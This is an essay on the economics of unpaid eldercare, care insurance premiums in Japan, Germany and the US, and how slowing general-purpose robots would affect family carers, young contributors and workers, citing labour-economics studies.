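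In the United States, 38.2 million people give unpaid care to someone aged 65 or over, and 55% of them are women, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unpaid Eldercare in the United States* (2025). On any given day, 28% of these caregivers provide care, for an average of 3.9 hours. That adds up to about 42 million hours a day, the equivalent of seven million full-time jobs. Women's share of the hours is higher, at roughly 59%, because they are slightly more likely than men to provide care on a given day and spend slightly longer on it.

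Advocacy groups publish much larger numbers than the government. AARP's *New Report Reveals Crisis Point for America’s 63 million Family Caregivers* (2025), from the main American association of older people, includes those who care for younger people. The Medicare Rights Center, summarising the same research, gives an average of 27 hours a week and a female share of 61%, while the official figures work out at under eight hours a week per carer. Part of the gap comes from who counts as a carer, since the government includes anyone who helped more than once in three or four months. Part also comes from the method, because the government asks people to go through the previous day activity by activity and never counts time spent asleep, even for a woman who sleeps lightly because her husband wanders at night.

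In the 2021 census, Britain's Office for National Statistics counted about 5 million people in England and Wales who provided unpaid care to people of all ages. In England, about 10% of women and girls provided unpaid care, compared with under 8% of men and boys.

### A loss of ¥9 trillion

Japan's economy ministry has put a price on combining a job with family care. Its *経済産業省における介護分野の取組について* (2024) estimates that the economy will lose ¥9.18 trillion in 2030, in four parts:

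| Source of loss | Yen (trillions) |
|---|---|
| Lower productivity of people who work and provide care | 7.92 |
| Lost work of people who leave their jobs | 1.02 |
| Wasted spending on training them | 0.13 |
| Cost of hiring replacements | 0.12 |

People who quit get most of the public attention, but 86% of the estimated loss comes from people who stay in their jobs. The ministry expects 3.18 million of them in 2030 and assumes that each loses about 27.5% of their productivity. For the total to come to ¥7.92 trillion, a worker's normal output must be about ¥9 million a year:

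3.18 million × ¥9.05 million × 0.275 = ¥7.9 trillion.

The 27.5% figure is the weakest part. It comes from an online survey that asked 2,100 working carers to rate their performance since they began providing care, with 10 representing their performance before. The average was 7.4, excluding people who reported an improvement, and the ministry then adjusted for changes in how much work the carers did. People are poor judges of their own past performance, and some of these workers would have slowed down anyway as they aged. A survey that also followed colleagues without caring duties would be more convincing.

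The estimate also leaves out many women because it counts only people whose main activity is paid work. Adding those who work alongside housework or another main activity would raise the 2030 number from 3.18 million to 4.38 million, and 84% of all Japanese workers in that category are women. The estimate mostly measures what family care costs employers, and it puts no value on carers' own lost free time or health.

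### Why it is usually a woman

Suppose a widow needs ten hours of help a week that no paid worker can give. Her son earns ¥3,000 an hour and her daughter ¥1,500. The family would lose ¥1.56 million a year if the son cut his hours to help her, and half as much if the daughter did. So the daughter can end up providing the care even if nobody in the family believes that care is women's work. She then falls behind at work, which makes her the cheaper choice again when her father-in-law or husband needs help later.

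The pay gap behind this example is real. In Japan, 53% of female employees below executive level are in part-time, temporary or other non-regular jobs, against 22% of men. Income seems to matter in America too. *Family Caregiving in an Aging America* (2026), a survey of 8,750 adults republished by HispanicAd, found that among people with an aging parent, spouse or partner, those on lower incomes were much more likely to be caregivers. Caregiving itself lowers income, which could explain part of the link, and poorer families can buy less help.

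Social duty has also pushed care towards women, though less than it used to. Japanese families once expected a wife to nurse her husband's parents. *ARC Watching* (2024), a bulletin from the Japanese company Asahi Kasei, reports that a child's spouse was the main carer in about a fifth of cases in 2004. The ministry's surveys put the share at 11.2% in 2013 and 4.2% in 2025. Wages are unlikely to have changed enough to explain such a fall. Expectations have shifted, and far fewer older people live with a married child. Three-generation homes fell from 32.5% of households with someone in need of care in 2001 to 9% in 2025. Men's share of live-in main carers rose from 31.3% in 2013 to 36.5% in 2025.

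A third reason, largely separate from pay and duty, is that women tend to live longer than men and to marry men older than themselves. A wife is therefore more likely to nurse her husband than he is to nurse her, and equal wages would not change that.

### Lost pay, smaller pensions and worse health

A woman of 55 who earns ¥3 million a year and stops work for five years to look after her mother would lose ¥15 million in pay. Japan's earnings-related pension pays a retiree about 0.55% a year of the total wages on which she contributed, so her pension would also shrink by about ¥82,000 a year for life. Over 25 years of retirement, that is another ¥2 million, unless the state credits her for the missing years. She may also find only a worse-paid job at 60, or none.

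Most carers keep working, and their losses are harder to see. They turn down promotions, switch to part-time hours or use up their holidays on hospital visits. The economy ministry's *仕事と介護の両立支援に関する経営者向けガイドライン* (2026), a guide for company managers, notes that many employees hide their situation because they fear for their careers, and that some have to combine work and care for more than ten years.

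AARP reports that more than 13 million American caregivers, about one in five, struggle to look after their own health. Such surveys cannot measure how much of this difficulty results from caregiving. An 80-year-old woman caring for her husband would probably have health problems anyway, though lifting him several times a day is likely to make them worse.

### When governments expanded or cut care

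No government has slowed robots and then measured what happened to families. The nearest evidence comes from changes in the supply of paid care.

Japan introduced long-term care insurance in 2000 and restricted services for people with lighter needs in 2006, so researchers can study the effects of both expanding and cutting care. In *Spillover Effect of Japanese Long-Term Care Insurance as an Employment Promotion Policy for Family Caregivers* (2017), Fu, Noguchi and colleagues compared changes in carers' employment with changes among people whom the reforms should have affected less. Carers became more likely to work after 2000, by amounts that varied with age and sex, and the 2006 changes mostly had the opposite effect.

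Norway began giving its municipalities more money for home care in 1998. In *Lifting the Burden* (2017), Løken, Lundberg and Riise studied the adult children of older people who lived without a partner. Where home care expanded more, daughters took fewer work absences of over two weeks. The effect was strongest for daughters without siblings, and there was none for sons. This fits the idea that one relative, usually a daughter, provides care when nobody else will.

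Other studies found smaller effects. *Availability of Long-Term Care Facilities and Middle-Aged People's Labor Supply in Japan* (Kondo, 2017) compared regions where nursing home capacity grew at different rates and found no clear effect on whether middle-aged people worked. Geyer and Korfhage (2018) studied Germany's care insurance, which began in 1995 and lets families take cash instead of services. After it started, employment fell among men who lived with a person in need of care and hardly changed among women. The form of help matters as well as the amount, because cash makes it easier for a relative to stay at home, while services make it easier to go out to work.

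Women's employment probably did respond to paid care, then, but modestly and not everywhere. Japan's employment survey also suggests that the room for improvement is limited:

| Group | Carers in work, 2022 | Everyone in work, 2022 | Gap in 2022 (points) | Gap in 2017 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 50–54 | 71.8% | 78.8% | 7.0 | 9.3 |
| Women aged 55–59 | 68.2% | 74.6% | 6.4 | 8.7 |
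| Men aged 50–54 | 88.5% | 92.8% | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Men aged 55–59 | 85.5% | 90.7% | 5.2 | 3.6 |

If care caused the whole employment gap for women in their fifties, it would be keeping roughly 90,000 of 1.3 million female carers out of work. The true number could be lower, because a woman who already has no job is the obvious person to ask when a parent falls ill.

Care insurance did not end reliance on families either. In *仕事と介護の両立に向けて* (2024), 櫻井雅仁 of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute notes that relatives were still the main carers in about 70% of cases, even though the scheme's founders had promised to make care society's responsibility. The number of people leaving jobs to provide care fell from 145,000 in the year to October 2007 to 101,000 five years later, and has stayed near 100,000 since.

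### From home helpers to robots

These studies may overstate how much robots would help carers, because they covered services that free up long blocks of time. A day centre takes a frail person out of the house from morning until late afternoon, so a daughter can hold a job during those hours. A machine that saves her ten minutes at breakfast and twenty at bedtime makes her day easier but does not let her go to an office.

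How much a robot could help depends on which tasks wear relatives out. In *护工不是人* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 脑极体 divides care into bodily, emotional and cognitive labour. It argues that people most want machines to do the bodily part, such as lifting and bathing, which machines do worst. Machines are much better at monitoring, reminders and conversation. The outlet expects robots to reach care institutions before homes, where every room is different and liability for accidents is harder to assign.

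| Task | What machines can do now | What is left to the relative |
|---|---|---|
| Lifting and turning | Hoists and convertible beds take some of the weight | Operating them and steadying the person |
| Bathing and using the toilet | Little at home | Nearly all of it |
| Watching at night | Sensors report a fall or an empty bed | Getting up when the alarm sounds |
| Supervising someone with dementia | Reminders, conversation, exercise videos | Stepping in when the person is upset or goes outside |
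| Organising care | Software tracks medicines and appointments | Decisions, and arguments with siblings |

Limits on general-purpose robots would not affect the last task, since software can fill in forms and compare day centres without a body. This help could matter a lot to many carers. The economy ministry's guide for managers lists finding information, dealing with professionals and making medical decisions among the mental burdens carers face in addition to the physical ones. Since a well-drafted limit would also exempt bed sensors, relatives would mainly lose future help with lifting, bathing and using the toilet, along with some of the housework.

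In American time diaries, 42% of carers did household tasks such as cooking and cleaning for the older person on days when they provided care, and 39% spent leisure time with them. Only 23% did anything in the category that covers physical and medical care, which also includes errands for someone in another household. A robot that could cook and clean might therefore help more families than one that could lift people, though the families with the heaviest burden are probably those who need help with lifting.

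Care unions complain that robots turn care workers into machine minders, and the same could happen to relatives. Suppose a robot takes over six trips to the toilet a day, each of which used to take a daughter 15 minutes. If it fails once a week and she spends half an hour sorting things out, it still saves her ten hours a week. But she cannot know which day it will fail, so she has to stay within reach every day. She gets more rest but is still not free to take a job. In a nursing home, staff are on duty anyway and can respond when a machine gets stuck. At home, someone outside the family would have to be on call before a relative could safely leave.

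The objection weakens the claim that robots would bring many women back to paid work, but a 78-year-old wife would still benefit from no longer having to lift her husband. All-day carers like her would probably lose the most if robots were slowed, and their loss would not show up in employment figures.

For the same reason, ¥9 trillion greatly overstates the yearly cost of restraint to Japanese carers and their employers. Once capable robots were ready, a year's delay would cost about ¥790 billion if they could prevent a tenth of the productivity loss, or ¥79 billion if they could prevent a hundredth. No study yet shows which is closer.

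### Numerous but rarely organised

Carers are a large group of voters. They make up about 6% of people aged 15 or over in Japan and, by the official count, 14% in the United States. But they have much less political weight than their numbers suggest, partly because few remain carers for long. Half of those in the American survey had been providing care for two years or less. A parent may die before the carer has learned how the system works and become angry about it. People who provide care for a decade have the strongest reason to campaign, but they probably have less time for it than other carers.

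Many carers keep quiet about their situation. Only 4.1% of Japanese carers discuss their worries with their employer, according to *「介護の悩みが職場に相談されない」を考える* by 須藤智也, also of the Dai-ichi Life Research Institute, and 59% said they had received no support at work or none that helped. The economy ministry found that Japanese television and newspapers cover work and elder care about a third as much as work and childcare. Carers who don't tell their manager about their caring role seem unlikely to base their vote on it, though there is little direct evidence on how they vote.

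Family caregivers have some organised support. In the United States, AARP uses its research to press Congress, states and employers for help, and the National Alliance for Caregiving's *When Care Becomes a Crisis* publicises cases such as Anita in Atlanta, who left her job early to look after her mother and worries about what will happen when her savings run out. In Japan, the trade union federation Rengo surveyed 1,000 people aged 40 or over for *老後のくらし方に関する意識調査2025*. Their most common concern about higher charges for care services was that the burden on families would grow. But Rengo is an awkward ally on robots, because it also speaks for workers whose jobs robots might threaten.

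Employers may have more political influence than the carers themselves. Japan's economy ministry calculates that a manufacturer with 3,000 staff loses about ¥624 million a year because employees struggle to combine work and care, which gives large companies a reason to lobby. So far the pressure has focused on working conditions. Since April 2025 Japanese law has required employers to tell staff about care leave and related support. When the ministry asked 2,098 working carers in a survey what they wanted from their companies, 1,026 chose more flexible leave and 971 chose remote work or flexible hours.

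## Would young taxpayers pay for slower robots or be protected by them?

A care shortage takes time from family caregivers and money from taxpayers and contributors. Japan's care insurance is pay-as-you-go, meaning this year's contributions and taxes pay for this year's care. If slower robots made care more expensive, people of working age would soon pay part of the extra cost. But slower robots might also keep their wages higher than they would otherwise be.

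### Who pays for care at each age

In Japan, premiums cover half the cost of insured care, and the Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare splits that half between people aged 65 or over and people aged 40 to 64 according to their numbers. With 35.85 million people in the older group and 41.88 million in the younger, the older group's share of the total is

50% × 35.85 / (35.85 + 41.88) = 23%.

The younger group's share has fallen from 33% in 2000 to 27% now as the older group has grown. Even so, according to the ministry's figures, the monthly levy per person aged 40 to 64, including the employer's part, tripled from ¥2,410 in fiscal 2000 to ¥7,483 in fiscal 2026. The standard monthly premium for people aged 65 and over roughly doubled, from ¥2,911 to ¥6,225.

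Employees pay a percentage of their wages for long-term care insurance. The Japan Health Insurance Association, which mainly covers people in smaller companies, raised its rate from 1.59% to 1.62% in March 2026, according to its *令和8年度 介護保険料率について* (2026). On monthly pay of ¥340,000, the employee and the employer each pay ¥2,754. The rate was 1.13% in 2008 and peaked at 1.82% in 2023.

Japanese workers under 40 pay no long-term care premiums. Apart from pension contributions, they support older people mainly through taxes, which help fund care, and health insurance, which helps fund medical treatment. In 2026, 3.24 percentage points of the association's health insurance rates go towards older people's medical care, whatever the employee's age. A 25-year-old and her employer pay twice as large a share of her wages for this as a 50-year-old and his employer pay for long-term care.

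German employees start earlier, paying care contributions from their first proper job. The 2025 rate is 3.6% of pay, generally split with their employer. Childless people over 23 pay an extra 0.6 percentage points, and pensioners contribute too. If care became more expensive, a German in her twenties would notice it on her payslip, while a Japanese worker of the same age would notice it mostly through taxes, if at all.

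### From a care worker's raise to a payslip

Without better machines, a care worker in 2040 will probably take about as long to wash someone as one does now. Her pay still has to keep up with pay elsewhere, or she will leave for another job. Services that cannot become more productive therefore grow more expensive as the rest of the economy gets richer, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease.

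Cost disease alone does not raise the contribution rate, however. If all wages rise by 2%, the care bill and the pay people contribute from both rise by about 2%. The rate rises when care workers' pay grows faster than other people's, or when the number of frail people per contributor increases. Japan is likely to face both, because care workers are scarce and the population is aging. A 25-year-old today will start paying care premiums in 2041, when there will be far fewer contributors for each very old person than there were in 2000.

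Under Japanese law, an insurer bases its care rate on the amount it must hand over for care, divided by the expected total pay of its members aged 40 to 64. The association expects to hand over ¥1.1485 trillion in fiscal 2026, according to its budget forecast. Suppose restraint leaves care homes so short of help that they must raise pay by 10%, and assume that staff account for 65% of the cost of care. Then:

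1. The cost of care rises by 6.5%, since 10% × 65% = 6.5%.
2. The association's payment rises to about ¥1.223 trillion.
3. If its members' pay stays the same, the care rate rises from 1.62% to about 1.73%.
4. An employee on ¥340,000 a month pays ¥179 more, and so does the employer.

Economists usually expect employers to recover much of their share through lower wages, so the worker's real loss may approach ¥358 a month. The standard premium for people aged 65 and over would rise by about ¥405. An older person would therefore pay more of the extra premium than a typical employee, and someone under 40 would pay none. Taxes would cover as much of the increase as both groups' premiums combined. The government would probably borrow some of that tax-funded share, and today's young people would later help service the debt.

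Osaka's recent experience suggests that growing use of services has raised premiums more than care workers' pay has. The city's standard premium for people aged 65 and over rose by ¥1,155 in 2024, to ¥9,249 a month. The city told residents that about ¥141 of this came from the national increase in care fees and much more from growing use of services. Robots could reduce the cost of each hour of care, but they would not stop the number of frail people from growing.

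### When better machines make the young poorer

The opposite case comes from overlapping-generations models, in which young and old people live side by side and each generation grows old in turn. In the simplest versions, people work when they are young, save part of their wages and live off those savings when they are old. The savings are invested in machines, so the old own the machines that young workers compete with.

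*Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery* (Sachs and Kotlikoff, 2012) assumes that all young workers are unskilled. The young invest their savings in machines and in their own skills, and earn returns on both when they are older. Machines and unskilled workers do routine work, which combines with skilled work to produce the economy's output.

Better machines have two effects on a young worker's wage. They compete with her, but they also increase the output that skilled workers can use, which could raise demand for her help. Her wage falls if

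*ε*ML > *ε*SN / *θ*.

Here *ε*ML measures how easily machines replace unskilled workers, *ε*SN how easily routine work replaces skilled work, and *θ* is skilled labour's share of output. If *θ* is 0.5 and *ε*SN is 1, her wage falls whenever *ε*ML is above 2.

In the numerical example, machines are perfect substitutes for unskilled workers and suddenly become ten times as productive. For each young worker, the machines used to do the work of 1.13 people, and they now do the work of 11.3.

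| | Before | When machines improve | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young worker's wage | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Stock of machines | 1.13 | 1.13 | 0.57 |
| Stock of skills | 1.42 | 1.42 | 0.44 |
| Total output | 18.11 | 51.88 | 22.66 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those then young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

The young save half their wages, so when their wages halve, their investment halves too. The next generation starts with fewer machines and fewer skills, and its wages fall further. The only people who gain are those already old when the machines improve, and their lifetime wellbeing nearly doubles, to 11.22. Everyone born later is worse off, even though the economy produces 25% more than before.

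Slowing the machines would protect the young in this model, but a temporary delay would protect only some of them. If a government held back the better machines for one period, people who were young during the delay would earn the old wage, buy machines, and collect the windfall when the machines improved. Later generations would be just as poor as without the delay. A period in the model is half an adult life, so a five-year pause would not achieve even this.

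Sachs and Kotlikoff would rather tax the windfall than stop the machines. In their example, the government takes about a fifth of the machines from the old, keeps those machines running and pays the profits to each new generation of young people. Every generation is then better off than if the machines had never improved.

### Software that outlives its makers

Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues (2015) reach a similarly bleak result with a different model in *Robots Are Us*. Skilled workers can write code or work in services. Code and physical capital together produce goods, and old code works as well as new code for as long as it lasts. In the simulation, code at first lasts only one period, until a breakthrough lets 70% of it survive into the next.

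Demand for programmers rises at first because their code lasts longer. Wages rise by 7.6%, and the lifetime wellbeing of people who are young at the time rises by 14.2%. But as old code accumulates, there is less work for new programmers. They move into services, where pay falls too. In the long run, wages are 24.8% lower than before the breakthrough, national income is 4.2% lower, and each new generation is 16.5% worse off.

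Better technology can leave the whole economy poorer because workers who earn less also save less, and they put part of their savings into the rights to old code instead of new buildings and equipment. The stock of physical capital falls by about 65%.

The result reverses if people save much more. In the first simulation, the young save 20% of their resources. If they save 85%, national income ends up 16.8% higher and later generations are better off, although wages are still slightly lower. No country's young people save that much, but the comparison shows that the outcome depends heavily on who accumulates capital.

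The model gives little support for slowing robots in particular. The damage it describes comes from durable software, which would keep accumulating if a government limited only physical robots.

### Would a robot tax help the young?

Gasteiger and Prettner (2020), in *Automation, Stagnation, and the Implications of a Robot Tax*, use a simpler model to find out why such models are so gloomy. Output *Y* depends on traditional capital *K*, such as buildings and assembly lines, on the number of workers *N*, and on robots *P*, each of which can replace a worker:

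*Y* = *K*^*α* (*N* + *P*)^(1−*α*).

The wage is

*w* = (1 − *α*) (*K* / (*N* + *P*))^*α*,

so more traditional capital raises it and more robots lower it. Savers buy whichever kind of capital earns more, until both earn the same. That happens when *K* / (*N* + *P*) equals *α* / (1 − *α*). If *α* is one third, the ratio is always one half and the wage is stuck at about 0.53. When savings rise, people buy more of both kinds of capital and the wage stays where it was.

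The young can save only from this fixed wage, so each generation invests no more per person than the last, and the economy stops growing. In the standard alternative model, households also save out of their profits, and the same robots can keep the economy growing indefinitely. Gasteiger and Prettner's point is that whether growth continues depends on an assumption about saving that economists often treat as harmless; they do not predict stagnation.

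They then add a tax on firms' use of robots and give the revenue to working-age adults. The tax encourages firms to invest in traditional capital, which raises wages and therefore saving. In a version of the model where robots replace workers less perfectly, the best tax rate is about 55%. But the gain in wellbeing is worth only a few hundredths of 1% of output, and a tax that is too high does harm.

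Even that gain depends on countries acting together, because owners can move their robots to a country without the tax and export what the robots make. Gasteiger and Prettner suggest thinking of the OECD countries as a whole. They also cite work by Prettner and Strulik in which a robot tax discourages invention and makes future generations poorer. A robot tax might still be worthwhile for safety reasons, but in this model the young have little other reason to want one.

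### Weak robots and missing first jobs

Mediocre robots may be worse for the young than either very good robots or none. Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015) found in *Robots* that small improvements in robots could lower wellbeing in the long run even where large ones would raise it. This is because a robot that is barely cheaper than a worker replaces the worker but adds almost nothing to economic output.

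*Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) applies this idea to careers. In its model, people do junior work to gain the experience they need for better-paid senior work. If machines take over junior tasks but save little money, junior pay falls and senior pay rises by about as much. Fewer people enter these careers because they would have to wait longer for the reward. The economy eventually runs short of experienced people and produces less. Workers who are already senior gain, because they get the higher senior pay without having worked for the lower junior pay.

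Asriyan and colleagues estimate that robots can do 21% of junior tasks in the United States but only 6% of senior ones. They find that pay rises more steeply with age, and employment falls more, in industries where automation is concentrated in junior work. Even so, if robots cut costs by about 30%, as earlier research suggests, they raise output by about 2.6% in the model, compared with 3.5% without the effect on careers.

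*Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models a related loss, in which automating entry-level work can take away novices' chance to learn practical skills by working beside experts. A trainee who never washes or dresses residents may be slower to notice when one of them is ill.

These results complicate the case for mild limits on robots. Limiting grip strength or speed might make robots safer but leave them just useful enough to replace beginners. Young workers could be better off waiting for good robots than getting deliberately weak ones early.

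In other recent models, much depends on whether machines help workers or replace them. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI replaces labour in some tasks but makes labour more valuable across the economy, so progress raises wages. Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026), in *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, instead find that AI shifts income towards capital, which favours older households with assets over young workers. They model a small open economy, where foreigners can finance investment, so the spiral of falling savings in the earlier models should be weaker, but young workers can still fall behind the owners of capital.

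### Replacement, ownership and tax

Whether slower robots would help or hurt the young therefore depends mainly on what robots do to wages and who receives the profits.

| If robots would mostly | Slowing them would probably |
|---|---|
| Make workers more productive | Lower young people's pay and raise their contributions |
| Replace workers, with older owners keeping the profits | Protect young people's pay, at the price of somewhat higher contributions |
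| Replace workers, with the state sharing out the profits | Protect their pay but cost them their share of the profits |

Wages matter far more than care contributions unless care becomes very expensive. In the example of a 10% raise for care workers, the extra premium for someone aged 40 to 64 would be about 0.1% of pay, including the employer's half. If workers of that age also had to pay all the extra tax, the total would be about 0.3%. A 1% rise or fall in their wages would outweigh that. But if care workers' pay had to rise by 50%, the cost could reach 1.5% of other people's pay, and the effect on wages would no longer clearly be larger.

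Robots might also affect the wages of young and old workers differently. *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025) reports that older workers are more likely than younger ones to have jobs in which AI is expected to help them. That finding is about AI in general and may not hold for care work. Japanese nursing homes with robots employed more people than other homes, which suggests that the robots assisted workers more than they replaced them.

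The ownership of robots is easier to change than the technology. A young worker whose pension fund holds shares in robot makers gets some of the profits, but she may wait 40 years for them. Taxes on those profits could help her sooner, because taxes pay for half of Japan's insured care. Che and colleagues warn that redistribution reduces efficiency, and that how much a country can do depends on its public finances and the age of its population.

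### The young will grow old too

A 25-year-old in 2026 will turn 85 in 2086. A five-year delay now is unlikely to leave her without a care robot then, but a permanent ban could, and she might have no children to look after her. People in their fifties have more reason to worry, because they are paying premiums now and may need help in the 2050s, when a long delay could still affect what robots can do and how much they cost.

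The young also have the most years to lose if advanced AI causes a catastrophe. According to life tables for Japan in 2014, a 20-year-old could expect to live about 64 more years and an 85-year-old about seven. Someone who believes that restraint lowers this risk could reasonably accept higher contributions in return, though few young voters are likely to have weighed one against the other.

### Too few votes, even at full turnout

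Young people in Japan vote less than their elders. Okamoto (2020), in *Silver Democracy and Electoral System*, averaged turnout over nine elections to each house of parliament, up to 2014, and found that it was 39% among people in their twenties, 54% in their thirties and 76% in their sixties.

But low turnout is the smaller part of young people's political weakness. Okamoto simulated a vote on cutting public pensions, a reform that would benefit people under 40 and make everyone older worse off. The under-40s won 21% of the vote. If everybody had voted, they would have won only 28%, because there are too few of them. The simulation assumes that people vote only for their own lifetime benefit, though grandparents may also consider their grandchildren's interests. But it shows that campaigns to get young people to the polls would not be enough.

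People aged 40 to 64 are much stronger politically. They outnumber those over 65, vote at fairly high rates, and pay the working-age care premiums. But they also have parents who need care, so they could be angry about both higher premiums and a lack of robots.

Japanese parties have begun to compete for voters who resent deductions from their pay. The Democratic Party for the People went from 7 seats to 28 in the 2024 lower house election after promising to raise take-home pay, and did especially well among the young. The Japan Innovation Party campaigned in 2025 on cutting social insurance premiums by ¥60,000 a year per working-age person, mainly through savings in medical care. That October, it agreed to support a government led by the Liberal Democratic Party.

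These parties could turn against restraint if voters blamed it for higher premiums. But a 10% raise for care workers would cost the employee in the example about ¥2,100 a year, a small sum beside the promised ¥60,000. The care rate fell from 1.82% to 1.60% in 2024, twice the change that such a raise would cause. An increase caused by slower robots would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly changes unless a party or a robot maker pointed it out.

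## Which workers would slower robots protect?

Older workers as well as young ones have a stake in how fast robots spread. A welder, a warehouse picker and a care worker could each gain or lose from a slowdown, depending on whether robots would take over their work or help them do it.

Most of what economists know about how robots affect workers comes from studying industrial robots, the arms that weld, paint and assemble things in factories. These machines stay in one place and usually repeat one task, so they are an imperfect guide to general-purpose robots. But factories have used them for decades, long enough for researchers to see what happened to jobs and pay.

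### Factory robots in three countries

The best-known American results suggest that robots reduce employment and wages. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared commuting zones, areas within which most people both live and work. Zones with many jobs in industries where robots were advancing quickly, such as car making, lost more jobs and pay than others. One more robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. The most exposed zones had followed the same trends as the rest before 1990, so an older decline is unlikely to explain the losses. An earlier version (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2017) estimated reductions of 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points in employment and 0.25 to 0.5% in wages.

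Germany uses more robots per worker than America, but robots did not reduce its total employment. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) studied German regions from 1994 to 2014. Robots reduced employment in manufacturing, and services gained about as many jobs. Existing factory workers mostly stayed with their employer, often in a different role. Young people lost out because factories created fewer jobs for new workers. Slower robots would therefore have protected people who had not yet been hired, and who probably did not know that robots had reduced their chances of a factory job.

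In Japan, robots seem to have created jobs. *Robots and Employment* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2022) followed 13 industries from 1978 to 2017, using records of robot prices by task. Makers of transport machinery relied on welding robots, whose price fell steeply, while electronics makers mostly bought assembly robots, whose price fell less. Across these industries, each 1% fall in price led to 1.54% more robots and 0.44% more jobs. Employment rose among women, university graduates, workers aged 35 or under and workers aged 50 or over.

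Thirteen industries is a small sample, and something other than cheaper robots may have helped the industries whose robots became cheap. Adachi and colleagues tried to rule this out by using the prices of exported robots, which depend less on demand in Japan, and by leaving out the industries that bought the most robots, and the result held. They also compared Japanese regions and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%. They give the corresponding American figure as a 1.6% fall.

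Their model explains how robots can do either. The change in employment, in percent, is roughly

−*a* + (*ε* − *σ*) × *c*.

Here *a* is the share of workers' tasks that robots take over, and *c* is the resulting fall in production costs. *ε* measures how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, and *σ* measures how readily firms shift away from tasks that have become relatively expensive. Suppose robots take over 5% of the work and cut costs by 4%. If *ε* is 2 and *σ* is 0.5, employment rises by 1% because the firm sells more. If *ε* is only 0.5, meaning buyers respond much less to lower prices, employment falls by 5%.

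Japanese output grew where robots became cheaper, by about 0.6% for each 1% fall in their price. The extra sales were domestic, with no sign of higher exports, so Adachi and colleagues think other countries could see similar gains.

### Why scarce labour might matter

Robots don't have to push anyone out where jobs are going unfilled. Suppose a factory needs 100 people and can find only 80. Robots that do the work of 20 let it run at full capacity, and it may then hire more inspectors and repairers. If the factory already had all 100, the same robots would put 20 people out of work unless it sold more.

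ITIF (2021), summarising an earlier version of the Japanese study, links the job gains to strong demand for robots after the war, when Japan was short of workers. Theory also suggests that a scarcity of workers matters. As Eggleston and colleagues explain, a later model by Acemoglu and Restrepo implies that wages will not fall in countries that develop robots because their own workforce is aging, but could fall in countries that adopt the same robots because the technology has advanced elsewhere.

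Japan also differs in having adopted robots very early and in making its own, according to a column by the same researchers for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute. The study's employment figures include factories that build robots, so some of the gain may come from making robots instead of using them.

Method probably explains only part of the contrast with America. Adachi, Kainuma and colleagues (2019) applied Acemoglu and Restrepo's approach to Japanese regions, using robot counts instead of prices. They found no clear link between robots and total employment, and a positive link in manufacturing. This result is weaker than the later 2.2%, but it does not show job losses.

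The American losses may not be permanent either. Eggleston and colleagues cite work by Chung and Lee, who used the same framework and found that the effect on local employment became positive in more recent years. In Spain, Koch and colleagues followed industrial firms for 27 years and found that those adopting robots created jobs on balance, although a smaller share of their costs went to labour. But a firm can grow by taking customers from rivals without robots, so job gains at adopting firms do not prove that the whole industry employs more people.

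None of these studies directly tests the effect of labor scarcity. Scarcity is still a plausible reason to expect robots to harm workers less in aging countries, and it makes the American figures a poor basis for predicting how slowing robots would affect Japanese workers.

If the Japanese estimate also held for price increases, a tax that raised robot prices by 10% would reduce employment in the industries that use them by about 4.4%. That figure is probably too high, because the estimate combines the effects of robots becoming cheaper and more capable, and a tax would change only the price.

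### Who works beside a general-purpose robot?

A limit on general-purpose robots would do little for welders, because they compete with caged robot arms, which the limit would not cover. It would do more for people whose jobs have survived because they involve walking around and handling many different objects. These workers include warehouse pickers, packers, cleaners, truck loaders, and factory workers who carry parts between machines or fit them in awkward places.

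Transport workers would get uneven protection from a rule that covered only robots with hands. The rule would apply to humanoids that could unload vans, but not to driverless trucks, so drivers would need a broader law.

How much these workers would gain depends on the local supply of labour. In an American town with few other employers, a delay could keep people in work for several years. In a Japanese warehouse that can't fill its night shift, a delay might mean longer hours for the existing staff, though they could use the shortage to bargain for better pay. Studies of industrial robots can't establish how much workers would gain from delaying humanoids, which might eventually compete for the service jobs that displaced workers in Germany moved into.

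### What robots did to care jobs

In care, unlike manufacturing, cheaper production does not bring in more customers. Japan's nursing homes charge fixed fees and are almost full, so robots are largely unable to create jobs there in the way they did in factories. Homes also had room to cut staff when they bought robots. The long-stay homes in Eggleston and colleagues' study had far more staff than the legal minimum, with one care worker or nurse for every 1.2 residents, counting each part-timer as one person.

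The study covers 857 nursing homes in 2017. Homes with robots had 3% to 8% more staff than similar homes without them, but better management could explain the difference.

To better isolate the effect of robots on staffing, the researchers used the prefectures' subsidy plans to calculate how many subsidised robots each prefecture planned per nursing home. This number is the study's instrument, meaning that it affects how likely a home is to have robots but should not affect staffing in any other way. A prefecture that planned half a robot more per home had an adoption rate about 21 percentage points higher. If its homes also had more staff than their size, residents and local labour market would predict, the researchers could attribute the difference to robots.

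| Outcome | Estimated effect of having robots | Could chance explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Care workers | 28% more | Unlikely |
| Nurses | 39% more | Unlikely |
| All staff | 26% more | Unlikely |
| Care workers on regular contracts | 8% fewer | Yes |
| Care workers on flexible contracts | About twice as many | Unlikely |
| Nurses on flexible contracts | 78% more | Unlikely |
| Managers who call staff retention a problem | 26 percentage points fewer | Unlikely |
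| Yearly turnover of care workers | 9 percentage points lower | Yes |

The whole increase was among workers on flexible contracts, who are often part-time and get fewer benefits. This is not necessarily bad for them; the 2021 version of the study notes that more than 60% of such workers in long-stay homes did not want a regular post. The survey also counted people without recording their hours, so a home that replaced six full-time workers with twelve half-time ones would appear to have added staff, although residents would get no more care.

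Another reason to think that hours rose by less than headcount is that revenue did not rise measurably in homes with robots, even though a 28% increase in headcount would give the average home about 12 more care workers. Eggleston and colleagues accept that full-time equivalent staffing may not have changed.

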